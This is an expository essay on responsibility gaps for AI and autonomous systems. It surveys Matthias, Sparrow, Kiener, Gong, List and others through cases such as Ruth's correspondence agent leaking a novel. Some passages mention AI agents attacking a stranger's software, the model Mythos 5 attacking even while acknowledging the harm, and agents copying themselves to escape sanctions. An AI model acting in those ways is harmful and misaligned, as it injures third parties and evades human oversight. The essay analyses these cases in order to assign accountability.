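A car parked on a quiet street may satisfy this for days, but only for a few seconds if it has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a bend. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop. If the bend hides the car until she is 100 metres away, she will hit it unless she can steer around it.

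United Nations rules reflect this danger. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while stopping, for example to reach a hard shoulder. It must choose the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, but it may stop in its own lane if it can't reach a better one. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian to the kerb.

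The June 2026 rules may leave some of these dangers unreported. A manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a safe default state when it needs to. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a paper in which SAE International pointed out that the rules require no such report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic while stopping. A car that stops just beyond a bend could therefore count as a success. The experts who wrote guidance on the rules agreed to look later at collisions to which a vehicle's stopping place may have contributed.

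Some machines cannot stop on demand. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so designers commonly program a drone that loses its radio link to return to a chosen place or land. A ship keeps moving long after its engine stops. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore, and its engine shut down automatically when the cooling pumps failed. The shutdown protected the engine, but the ship drifted into the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six people working on it.

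Stopping an AI agent suddenly can leave its work half done, as with Priya's customer records. Programmers can avoid this by grouping the work into batches that take effect either completely or not at all. If the agent handles a record every five seconds in batches of 100, a stop that waits for the end of a batch may take more than eight minutes. With batches of ten, it takes at most 50 seconds.

Fifty seconds is acceptable when the agent is tidying billing addresses but far too long if it has begun to attack a stranger's software. Priya therefore needs one way to stop it that lets it finish its batch, and another that cuts off its access at once but leaves her with some records to repair.

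## The argument that no one is responsible

If Priya's agent attacks a stranger's software and she cuts off its access too late, the stranger will want to know who is to blame. Priya can say she only asked the agent to tidy billing addresses, and the developer can say it trained the agent not to attack anyone and tested it thoroughly. Some philosophers think both excuses may be valid, leaving nobody to blame, and call this a responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao study a different kind of gap, which concerns who could have prevented an outcome rather than who deserves blame for it.

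### Why learning machines seem different

The idea goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argued that learning machines upset the usual division of responsibility between manufacturers and users. Normally, a manufacturer describes in a manual how its product behaves, which gives the user enough control to take responsibility for the results. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual, so a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

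Sometimes no one is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. The vehicle falls into a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that resembles the hard stretches. It falls into a hole anyway. The technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sound, and that the vehicle's steering depended on data it gathered on Mars as well as on her program.

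Matthias adds three cases from more familiar settings. A learning lift system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist tells a healthy patient that she has the disease, because its programmer accepted more false alarms so that the program would miss fewer cancers. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

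In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct her mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If it keeps learning while in use, even the test results go out of date. It also learns by trial and error, so its makers have to let it make some errors. Matthias says the programmer changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

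We can set out the argument as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can know what it will do.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control and knowledge for some of the things it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias thinks that putting a human supervisor beside every machine would not solve the problem. Nobody can follow a system that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, and the cancer program exists because no expert is available. He does not favour giving these machines up either. Traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for simple programs that people can fully check, and he thinks most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the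 gap.

### From missing responsibility to a ban on weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a much more restrictive conclusion about weapons. He asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. His argument has a similar core, but adds a principle from the ethics of war:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths that occur in it.
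2. If an autonomous weapon kills people, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself.
3. None of them can justly bear responsibility for the deaths.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* sets out Sparrow's reasons for the third premise. A weapon that learns from its surroundings may make decisions that reflect its experience more than its original programming, so its designers can neither control nor predict them. The officer's orders influence the weapon but do not determine which targets it selects. The weapon itself could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as a human being's and expressed them in a way that made the same moral demands on us as other people do. We could still decide to hold the officer responsible, but Sparrow objects, in a passage quoted in Danaher's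 *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), that the officer would then sometimes answer for acts he could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the officer or to the people it may kill.

The weakest step may be Sparrow's principle about war. Suppose an artillery shell goes astray and kills people because of a flaw no inspection could have found. Nobody may be to blame for the deaths, but few people would conclude that using artillery is always wrong. If the principle requires someone to blame for every death, it rules out far more than autonomous weapons. A weaker principle might require only that someone be responsible for the decision to use a weapon and for deaths that a better decision would have avoided. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded town could meet that requirement.

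Sparrow later looked for a different basis for the objection. In *Robots and respect*, he reviews criticisms of autonomous weapons and finds that none of them rules out the ethical use of such weapons in limited roles against particular kinds of target. He then turns to the foundations of the principles for fighting justly.

### Controlling a risk without controlling the event

Matthias's second premise is plausible for particular events, such as one robot pet running into one child. But people are often to blame for harms they could not predict in detail. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night does not know whether a car is passing below, but his ignorance does not excuse him.

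The same applies to machines that a company sells in large numbers. Suppose a firm has 10,000 delivery robots on the streets, and each injures someone on average once every 100,000 days. The firm cannot predict who will be hurt, but it can expect about 37 injuries next year, and it could reduce that number by making the robots slower. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. In work that Oimann and Tollon discuss, Johannes Himmelreich argues instead that a commander who cannot control whether an autonomous weapon causes a particular harm may still control the risk of that harm, and can be responsible for that reason.

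Himmelreich's point shows that being unable to predict an event is not always an excuse. But it does not follow that whoever controls a risk is to blame for every harm that results, since some risks are worth taking. A surgeon who operates carefully on a consenting patient controls the risk of death, but she is not to blame if the patient dies.

Drawing on work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, Danaher also asks whether a reckless commander must have recognised the particular harm that occurred or only a general kind of harm. Commanders will nearly always be responsible if they need only foresee that a weapon might do something wrong, because using weapons always carries some risk, but they will hardly ever be responsible if they must foresee which people it will wrongly kill.

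*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes a reasonable middle position. A commander may be to blame if he knows that a weapon is unpredictable, has the training to understand what that means, and still uses it on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. He doesn't need to understand how the weapon reached its decisions, because knowing that it is unpredictable gives him a reason to keep it away from civilians.

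### Blaming people indirectly

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers can be indirectly to blame for a machine's conduct, much as a drunk driver is for his crash. The comparison is not exact, because the drunk driver is also the person who crashes. They respond that someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for the resulting accident, even though she was not in the car. Enablers are often far away when the harm occurs and did their work long before, so it is easy to overlook them and conclude too soon that nobody is to blame.

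Blame also passes through an innocent agent to the person who uses that agent to commit a crime. In an example Danaher uses, a woman mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and she is responsible for the poisoning. An officer who deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime is responsible in the same way, however autonomous the machine is.

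This also answers a worry that powerful people could exploit responsibility gaps. The philosopher Philip Pettit fears that people could arrange for an organisation to do wrong so that none of them could be blamed, and others have the same fear about technology companies and AI. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up an artificial agent to escape blame is to blame for doing so.

But indirect blame requires an earlier fault. The drunk driver should not have got into the car, the saboteur should not have touched the brakes, and the mother should not have mixed the poison. If the robot pet's designers took every reasonable precaution, they committed no such fault. Indirect blame therefore identifies someone responsible in many cases where no one seems to be, but not when harm follows from careful work.

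### Harms that are nobody's fault

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say that harm caused by careful work may be blameless. A responsibility gap requires blame that ought to go to someone but cannot, in addition to a victim and the absence of a culprit.

In one of Matthias's examples, a sandstorm hides the hole from the technician. He accepts that nobody is responsible and treats this as an ordinary accident. In another, the learning vehicle falls into a hole, the loss is the same, and the programmer is equally free of fault. It is not obvious why only the second event should leave a responsibility gap. He could point out that the second fall resulted from a decision and not from bad weather, but a decision calls for blame only if whoever made it can recognise moral reasons, which the vehicle cannot.

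Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar point about bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept such failures from robots if the robots reduce the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and failures are as rare as the technology allows.

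Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that no one is to blame for some harms, but doubt that this shows which harms those are. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care involves for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it involves for a system that learns. If engineers set the standard themselves, they may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect, while the public disagrees. English courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions about what counted as negligent treatment. They now rely on them less, partly because professional opinion can favour the profession.

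### Is a human wrongdoer the right comparison?

Many people feel that someone must be to blame because they imagine a human in the machine's place. Sparrow writes that a human who had done what the weapon did would immediately face a charge of war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this inference the anthropomorphic mistake. They say that if the machine is not a moral agent, a better comparison is a young child, who is not a moral agent either.

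Suppose a four-year-old releases the handbrake of a parked car, and the car rolls into a neighbour's leg. An adult who did this on purpose would deserve blame, but it does not follow that the same amount of blame is missing when a child does it. We would ask whether a parent was wrong to leave the child alone in the car and, if so, whether the parent had a good excuse.

A defender of Sparrow might fairly reply that nobody sends four-year-olds to war, but this supports his ban on autonomous weapons more than his claim that no one is responsible for what they do. Sending a child to make decisions about killing would be wrong because the child cannot understand or weigh the reasons against killing, and we would know whom to blame for sending the child. The same reasoning could count against autonomous weapons even if someone is always responsible for using them.

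### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. In outline, they argue:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
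3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So the first two claims cannot both be true.

The first two claims together define a responsibility gap, so if the argument works, the concept contradicts itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this result is milder than it seems, because it makes only the concept of a gap inconsistent. Others had taken responsibility gaps to show that our whole practice of holding people responsible is inconsistent.

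The argument needs an addition, because the fifth line is only that someone or something can be blamed. A company might be a moral agent in its own right, and so able to bear the blame even if none of its staff could, which would make both halves of the definition true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recognise that blaming the company would close such a gap. The contradiction arises only if the artificial agent cannot bear the blame itself, as is usually thought of machines.

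The argument depends mostly on its fourth line. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks derive it from the general principle that there is a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. They credit this principle to the philosopher Bart Streumer. It is plausible in many cases. For example, nobody has a reason to travel back to 1914 and prevent the First World War, however good it would be if someone did.

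Other cases are less clear. Suppose a man betrayed a friend and meant to apologise, but the friend died first. One might say that he still has a reason to apologise, and that this explains why the lost opportunity troubles him. A supporter of the principle would say that he used to have this reason and now has others, such as a reason to regret what he did or to help his friend's family. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the example shows that the principle is open to dispute but does not refute it.

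A more serious difficulty is that "possible" has two meanings here. In one sense, it is possible to blame anybody, including the innocent. In that sense the fourth line is easy to accept, but the second is false, since the stranger can blame Priya whether she deserves it or not. Those who believe in gaps take the second line to mean that nobody *deserves* the blame. For the argument to work, the fourth line must then mean that there is a reason to blame only if someone deserves it. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow just from a principle about what people can do.

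Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could defend the fourth line directly. Blame is always blame of someone, and it is fitting when that person deserves it. It is hard to see what fitting blame could mean when nobody deserves it. This seems the best case against the gap as they define it, but it relies on the nature of blame rather than on what is possible.

### What else could be missing

Defenders of the gap can avoid the contradiction by describing the gap without saying that blame is fitting. Himmelreich, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote, defines a gap as a case where a merely minimal agent does something and nobody is responsible for it, but a human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing. A merely minimal agent can decide and act but cannot respond to moral reasons.

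These three claims are consistent, so the incoherence argument does not apply to them. The charge of making the anthropomorphic mistake still applies, because the definition depends on comparison with a human. The case of the four-year-old and the handbrake would meet a version of the definition if the parents were not at fault, yet most of us would call it an accident. Himmelreich's definition therefore describes something that could happen but does not explain why it should worry anyone. Himmelreich also doubts that autonomous weapons create such gaps, because commanders control the risk.

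In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) gives a reason to worry even if nobody deserves blame for the harm robots cause. Victims of harm often want to see someone punished. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for a person who deserves punishment and find none. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and considers it much harder to close than a gap in legal liability. An insurer can pay a victim on a manufacturer's behalf, but one person can't deserve punishment in place of another.

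According to Oimann and Tollon, Steven Kraaijeveld objects that our desire for retribution is a poor guide to who deserves blame. He may be right, but the desire can cause trouble even if it is unjustified. If a grieving family and a hostile press demand a culprit, a prosecutor may charge the nearest technician. The technician could then receive too much blame, which is roughly the opposite of what Matthias feared.

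Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) likewise describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can attribute and the responsibility that strong intuitions demand. Gaps can therefore be a matter of degree. If an engineer's minor slip leads to 200 deaths, she may deserve some blame, but far less than the scale of the disaster seems to call for. Such a gap can arise without any learning machine, as when a driver glances at the radio for a second and kills a cyclist.

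### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, each in a different form of responsibility.

| Gap | What is lacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | A car crashes in a way that was avoidable, but that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot tell her patient why a program made its diagnosis. |
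| Public accountability | The ability of public officials to explain their decisions to the public | A welfare office relies on a private company's software and cannot say why it refused a claim. |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm and promote shared values | An engineer considers only the technical benefits of a product. |

Learning is one cause of these gaps, and the number of contributors is another. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from many other drivers, and agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Each contributor may have a good excuse, as also happens in large bureaucracies that use no AI.

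The public accountability gap arises largely from changes in who makes decisions. Welfare officials once met claimants in person and had considerable discretion. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who manage the data, and the public rarely sees their work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors in some American states who could not or would not explain why their welfare systems failed. If a company keeps its program secret, even perfectly readable code would not help a claimant.

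The active responsibility gap takes two forms. Someone may not realise she has an obligation, like a manager who believes her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern. Or someone may know her obligation but lack the skill or strength of character to meet it, like a poorly trained soldier who gives in to pressure to use a weapon illegally.

If the incoherence argument succeeds, or if the harm is blameless, the culpability gap no longer counts as a shortage of deserved blame. But because of the gap, people who expect to have a valid excuse still have less reason to be careful, and victims may still find it harder to get compensation.

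The two accountability gaps also remain. An office that cannot explain a decision had a duty to the claimant before it bought the system, and it could have met that duty then by choosing software it could explain or by keeping a trained official to review refused claims. So the office cannot excuse itself by arguing, as in the argument about blame, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The claimant still lacks an explanation, which matters even if nobody deserves blame for the refusal.

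The active responsibility gap is the easiest to defend. The manager could learn what her product does to its users, so the gap doesn't raise the puzzle of a duty that nobody can fulfil. It is also close to the control gap, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks regard as the real problem.

### Missing people or missing evidence

Sometimes a harm seems to be nobody's fault only because we do not know whose fault it is. Suppose four suppliers provide data for a car's software and one of them carelessly labels some cyclists as road signs. The car hits a cyclist, and that supplier is to blame, but the suppliers' records have been mixed together, so investigators may never find out which one it was.

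Peter Königs suggests that the whole debate may be about difficulties of this kind. As Oimann and Tollon describe his view, the problem is that it is hard to determine accurately how responsible each person is, not that no one is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, accepts part of this. He argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a faulty distribution of control, which better records alone would not correct.

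Oimann and Tollon argue that the supposed gap arises because no one is morally responsible, so the problem is not only missing knowledge, and tracing every cause and effect would not solve it. They take no position on whether such gaps exist.

The two problems differ in whether a perfect record of what everyone did and knew would resolve them. In the case of the four suppliers, investigators could use the record to identify the careless one. In the case of the learning vehicle on Mars, they would find only that everyone had acted reasonably. Königs's account fits the first case well, and probably many real ones, because large projects have many contributors and poor records. It cannot settle the second, where people still disagree about whether any responsibility is missing even when all the facts are known.

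### An old dispute about responsibility

Oimann and Tollon (2025) discuss that remaining disagreement and trace it to a dispute that began with the philosopher Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Before Strawson, most philosophers assumed that we should first establish whether a person *is* responsible, for example by asking whether she had control, and then decide whether to hold her responsible. On a common reading, Strawson reversed this order and argued that our practices of *holding* one another responsible, through resentment, gratitude and similar reactions, determine who is responsible.

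A problem with the second view is that toddlers would not become responsible just because most people began to resent them for their misdeeds. Its supporters usually answer that a reaction must be fitting, not merely common.

Oimann and Tollon examined the work of seven authors to see which view each seems to hold. Sparrow and Heather Roff believe in responsibility gaps and treat responsibility as depending on capacities such as autonomy and control. Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also begin with capacities, but are sceptical of the gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh begin with our practices of holding people responsible and deny that there is a gap. Tigard argues that we can ask people to explain themselves as well as blame them, and that we can adapt what we expect of them when technology changes. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who begins with practices and believes in gaps.

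This explains why some of these authors seem to talk past one another. Sparrow might see Tigard's proposal as a decision to blame people who lack control, while Tigard might think Sparrow treats one narrow form of responsibility as the only one.

The old dispute does not explain every disagreement, however. Sparrow and Himmelreich both think responsibility depends on control, but they disagree about whether a commander who controls only the risk of a harm has enough control to be responsible. Agreeing about Strawson would not settle that question. Oimann and Tollon themselves say that authors who share a starting point could make progress by examining particular systems, since most of the debate has been about weapons and vehicles in general.

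In psychological studies, people readily attribute responsibility to robots and sometimes seem willing to blame them. Those who begin with capacities need to explain why this reaction is a mistake. Those who begin with practices have a harder task, because if our reactions determine who is responsible, they must either take the blaming of robots seriously or show that it is not fitting.

### A careful maker and a harm nobody could foresee

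A hypothetical case can test all these positions. A firm makes a robotic cart that carries linen around hospitals at night. When someone is in the way, the cart plays a short chime, and it learns which chimes work best. The firm limits how loud the chimes can be and rules out flashing lights because they can trigger epileptic seizures. It asks doctors to look for other dangers, runs trials in twenty hospitals for a year, and gives the staff a stop button and a number to call.

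One night the cart plays five notes that it has never combined. They give a patient a kind of seizure that no doctor has recorded, and he breaks his hip.

| Position | Result for this case |
|---|---|
| Matthias | There is a gap, because nobody could predict or control the choice of notes. |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | There is no gap. The firm has no earlier fault to trace the injury to, so it is a blameless accident. |
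| Himmelreich's definition | There is no gap. A human porter who whistled the same five notes would not be responsible either. |
| Danaher | There is a retribution gap if the patient or his family want someone punished. |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Nobody is culpable, but the firm and the hospital should be able to explain how the cart chose its chimes and what they did to make it safe. |
| Königs | If the records are complete, there is no hidden culprit to find. |
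| Tigard | There is no gap. People can ask the firm to explain itself without blaming it. |

Sparrow's argument for a ban does not apply here because it relies on a principle about war. Of the other positions, only Matthias's implies that some responsibility is missing, rather than a target for the family's anger. His conclusion is hard to defend in this case. If the porter had whistled the tune, we would call the injury bad luck, and we have no new reason to look for someone to blame just because a machine generated it. It is a separate question whether the firm should explain itself or pay for the patient's treatment even if it was not at fault.

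The verdicts change if we alter one detail. Suppose that for three nights the patient had covered his ears and hurried away whenever he heard the chime, and the cart kept playing it because it cleared the corridor quickly. A porter who did this would deserve blame. If the firm is still blameless, Himmelreich's definition now implies a gap, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would compare the cart to a small child who has learned that a certain noise makes adults leave the room.

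But it is now much less plausible that the firm is blameless. It could not have foreseen the seizure, but it should have foreseen that a machine which learns to clear people out of its way might learn to distress them. It could have limited how often the cart repeats a chime or had it alert a nurse when someone covers his ears. The porter is blameworthy because he can see the patient's distress, and a careful designer would have asked what the cart would do in the same situation. Designers cannot anticipate everything that a person who was present would notice, so there may still be a few cases in which a human would be to blame but the maker is not.

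The firm's excuse in the original case also ends when the hospital reports the seizure, because the firm then knows that the five notes are dangerous. If 5,000 of its carts share what they learn, the same chime could be playing in hospitals across the country by the following night. A second patient's injury would be the firm's fault if it had time to withdraw the chime and did not.

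## Proposals for who should answer

The patient who broke his hip after a robotic cart played five unlucky notes might accept that nobody was to blame but still want someone to explain what happened. Philosophers disagree about who owes him an explanation and whether anyone owes him more than that. We can compare their proposals using a single hypothetical case.

Ruth runs a small publishing house, and an AI agent handles her correspondence overnight. Omar, a novelist, has sent her an unpublished novel. Ruth's instructions forbid the agent to send manuscripts outside the firm. She tested it for a month before relying on it, and she reads its logs every Friday. One night the agent sends a bookseller the novel's cover image. A design program and the agent's file converter each work properly alone, but together they have stored the whole novel in the image file as hidden data. No one had seen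 this happen before or had reason to expect it. The novel appears online, and Omar loses a contract worth $100,000.

### Owing an account without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person must answer for a harm if she meets two conditions:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Ruth meets both conditions, although she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from legal strict liability, under which care is no defence, because Ruth can still escape blame by showing that she was careful. To answer, she must give her reasons for acting as she did, which an eyewitness could not do. The answer can be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough.

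Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. If he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear from him how it happened and what care he took, even if they already know the facts. The argument builds on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner:

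1. If someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason remains and calls for the next best thing. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.
2. The driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe, and a child died.
3. The next best thing now includes showing the parents respect, which he would fail to do if he refused to answer them.
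4. So he owes them an answer.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The second step is open to dispute, because the driver took all the care he had reason to take. Kiener replies that the driver still fell short in another sense, since his precautions were meant to keep the child safe and did not. The third step shows that the driver should not be callous, but neither should a witness at the roadside. Unlike the witness, the driver caused the death, so Kiener's view depends on whether causing harm without fault is enough to give the parents a right to an answer.

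The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no judgement to reconsider. He also says that a person must have had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did. Ruth had no such opportunity, because she was asleep and could not have foreseen the leak.

Baum, Kiener and their colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that answerability does require an opportunity, but that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. Ruth had one when she wrote her instructions and tested the agent. In taking those precautions, she was responding to the reasons against leaking manuscripts.

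This reply explains why Ruth must answer for her precautions. It is less clear that she must also answer for the leak, since she used her earlier opportunity as well as anyone could. Shoemaker could say that Omar may ask how she protected his book, and that once she has told him, she owes him nothing more. Both views would usually lead to the same conversation. They differ when Omar already knows that Ruth was careful, because Kiener thinks he may still demand to hear it from her.

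### What an agent's owner must answer for

The owner of an AI agent deliberately gives up control over its individual messages. Baum and colleagues point out that if she could be responsible only for harmful messages she controlled, there would nearly always be a responsibility gap. They ask instead whether her instructions protected the people her role required her to protect, and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risks.

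After a leak, Ruth might justify it, excuse it, show that it was outside her role, or deny that her agent caused it. If she can do none of these, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise. If she had never read the logs, she would probably be to blame in the ordinary way. If her instructions were good but the agent failed to follow them, the agent's provider would have to answer. Omar still has a right to an answer even if Ruth cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

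Strict answerability does not settle who should compensate Omar, and Baum and colleagues treat that as a separate question.

### Too many people to ask

The agent's provider, the maker of the design program, and Ruth all contributed to the leak, and each had an obligation to guard against leaks. Kiener holds that each is fully answerable. Responsibility in this sense does not shrink as more parties contribute, because one party's contribution does not excuse another.

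In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol has written software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip wet roads poorly. The car crashes because of the software and the tyres together, so Carol and Dan must both answer for it. If one of them contributed more, that person may have a stronger obligation to answer, and the victims might reasonably approach them first. Someone who designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation did not contribute to the crash, so they do not have to answer for it.

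Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. It is then impractical to make everyone responsible answer, but unjust to pick a few people arbitrarily. Suppose 200 people worked on Ruth's agent, and copies of it leak 1,000 files a year. If each person answered for every leak, they would have to give 200,000 answers a year in total.

Kiener proposes that someone take responsibility by declaring that she does. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, but the declaration doesn't have to do so if everyone is already answerable. It only has to give others permission to hold this person answerable, which removes the injustice of singling her out. For example, the head of the company that provides Ruth's agent could offer to answer Omar's questions. This may work well for explanations, since one well-informed person can often explain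 on behalf of 200. However, it relies on somebody volunteering, and when several parties are answerable, each may leave it to the others.

Kiener also suggests that a fair practice of answering might remove the need for blame, except where an answer reveals a fault. Anyone who still believes in a responsibility gap would then have to say what blame would add. They could reply that an explanation would not close Danaher's retribution gap.

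### Accepting responsibility in advance

If someone accepts responsibility before a system starts to run, victims know whom to ask. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do, even if she has no other connection to their actions. In exchange for the prestige of her office, she gives up some of her freedom to events she cannot predict.

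The proposal to assign responsibility by agreement works better for answerability and compensation than for blame. If a general signs an agreement to take responsibility for a robot and it kills a farmer, she may owe the family an explanation, compensation and her resignation, because she promised to accept these consequences. But she does not necessarily deserve punishment for a death she could not have prevented.

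The arrangement is also unfair if the general has no real authority over the robots. A general who can refuse to deploy them, or withdraw them after a failure, has some power to go with her responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene.

In the case of Omar's novel, the proposal identifies whom he should ask only if somebody signed a promise to answer for leaks. If the provider's chief executive had made that promise, for example, Omar could go to her.

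### Those who gave up control and hoped to benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule that requires no promise. When nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should fall primarily on people who did two things:

- They intentionally and voluntarily used control that they had earlier, and so caused the situation to be out of control now.
- They expected to benefit personally when they did so.

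The rule fits the common idea that whoever hopes to gain from a risk should not leave others to bear it. Ruth chose to save time by letting an agent handle her letters, so she is responsible for the leak. The provider is also responsible if selling an agent that works unsupervised counts as making the situation uncontrolled.

Gong's claim that every apparent responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions is doubtful. Suppose a retired programmer writes an agent for a food bank and gives it away, and the food bank's volunteers use it only to feed more people. If the agent leaks the clients' addresses, nobody involved meets the second condition, because nobody expected to gain personally. One could count the satisfaction of helping as a personal benefit, but then the condition would exclude almost nobody who acts voluntarily.

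The rule can also make the victim responsible. A patient who chooses a surgical robot over a human surgeon because she hopes to recover faster voluntarily gives up control and expects to benefit. If the robot injures her and nobody is at fault, she seems to be responsible for her own injury under the rule. Omar could be in the same position if he had agreed to let Ruth's agent handle his book in return for a quicker decision. The rule could avoid this result by applying only to people who impose a risk on others.

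### Holding the system itself responsible

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to organisations. A company can pursue goals and make decisions that no single employee chose, and we often hold the company itself responsible. List tentatively argues that an AI system could also be responsible if it could make moral judgements and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transferred liability to somebody else.

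The comparison between AI systems and companies is weakest where responsibility is meant to influence behavior. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company's legal responsibility ultimately leads back to identifiable people. They can lose money, feel ashamed and change the company's policies. An AI system need not include any such people. *No One to Blame* quotes an engineering manager who could not imagine how sanctions against an AI would work.

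Some current models can state moral reasons but do not reliably act on them. In the replays of the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that its attack would harm a real person, but it often attacked anyway. We would blame a human who did this, but the model's behavior may show that its statements about moral reasons have little influence on its actions. If so, it would not meet List's condition.

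Even if Ruth's agent were a moral agent, it would not be to blame for the leak, because it had no more reason than she did to suspect that the picture contained a novel. At most, it would owe Omar an explanation.

Leibo and colleagues reach a similar proposal without asking whether an AI can be a moral agent. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. An AI could be subject to sanctions, for example, without having a vote. They think requiring an owner for every agent is not enough, because owners may die or hide behind shell companies. A limited form of personhood would let courts act against the agent itself. Just as a court can order the sale of a ship to pay for damage the ship has caused, it could seize an agent's money or halt its software.

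An agent would need money for this to work. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, and compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. If Ruth's agent held $5,000 and her liability were limited to that amount, Omar would recover a twentieth of what he lost.

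No AI system has legal personhood so far. *Operational Agency* (2026) summarises the views of critics who fear that developers and deployers would use an AI "person" to shield themselves from liability. Air Canada has already tried a similar defence. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the airline told a tribunal that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

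An agent might also avoid a penalty by copying itself under a new identity, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest keeping permanent records of which agent created which. They also suggest that the companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve agents under sanction. These measures depend on the suppliers' cooperation, and it might then be more practical to bring claims against the suppliers than against the agent.

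The case for personhood is strongest when no owner can be found. Suppose Ruth had died a year before the leak and nobody had switched off her agent. The proposals would then assign responsibility as follows.

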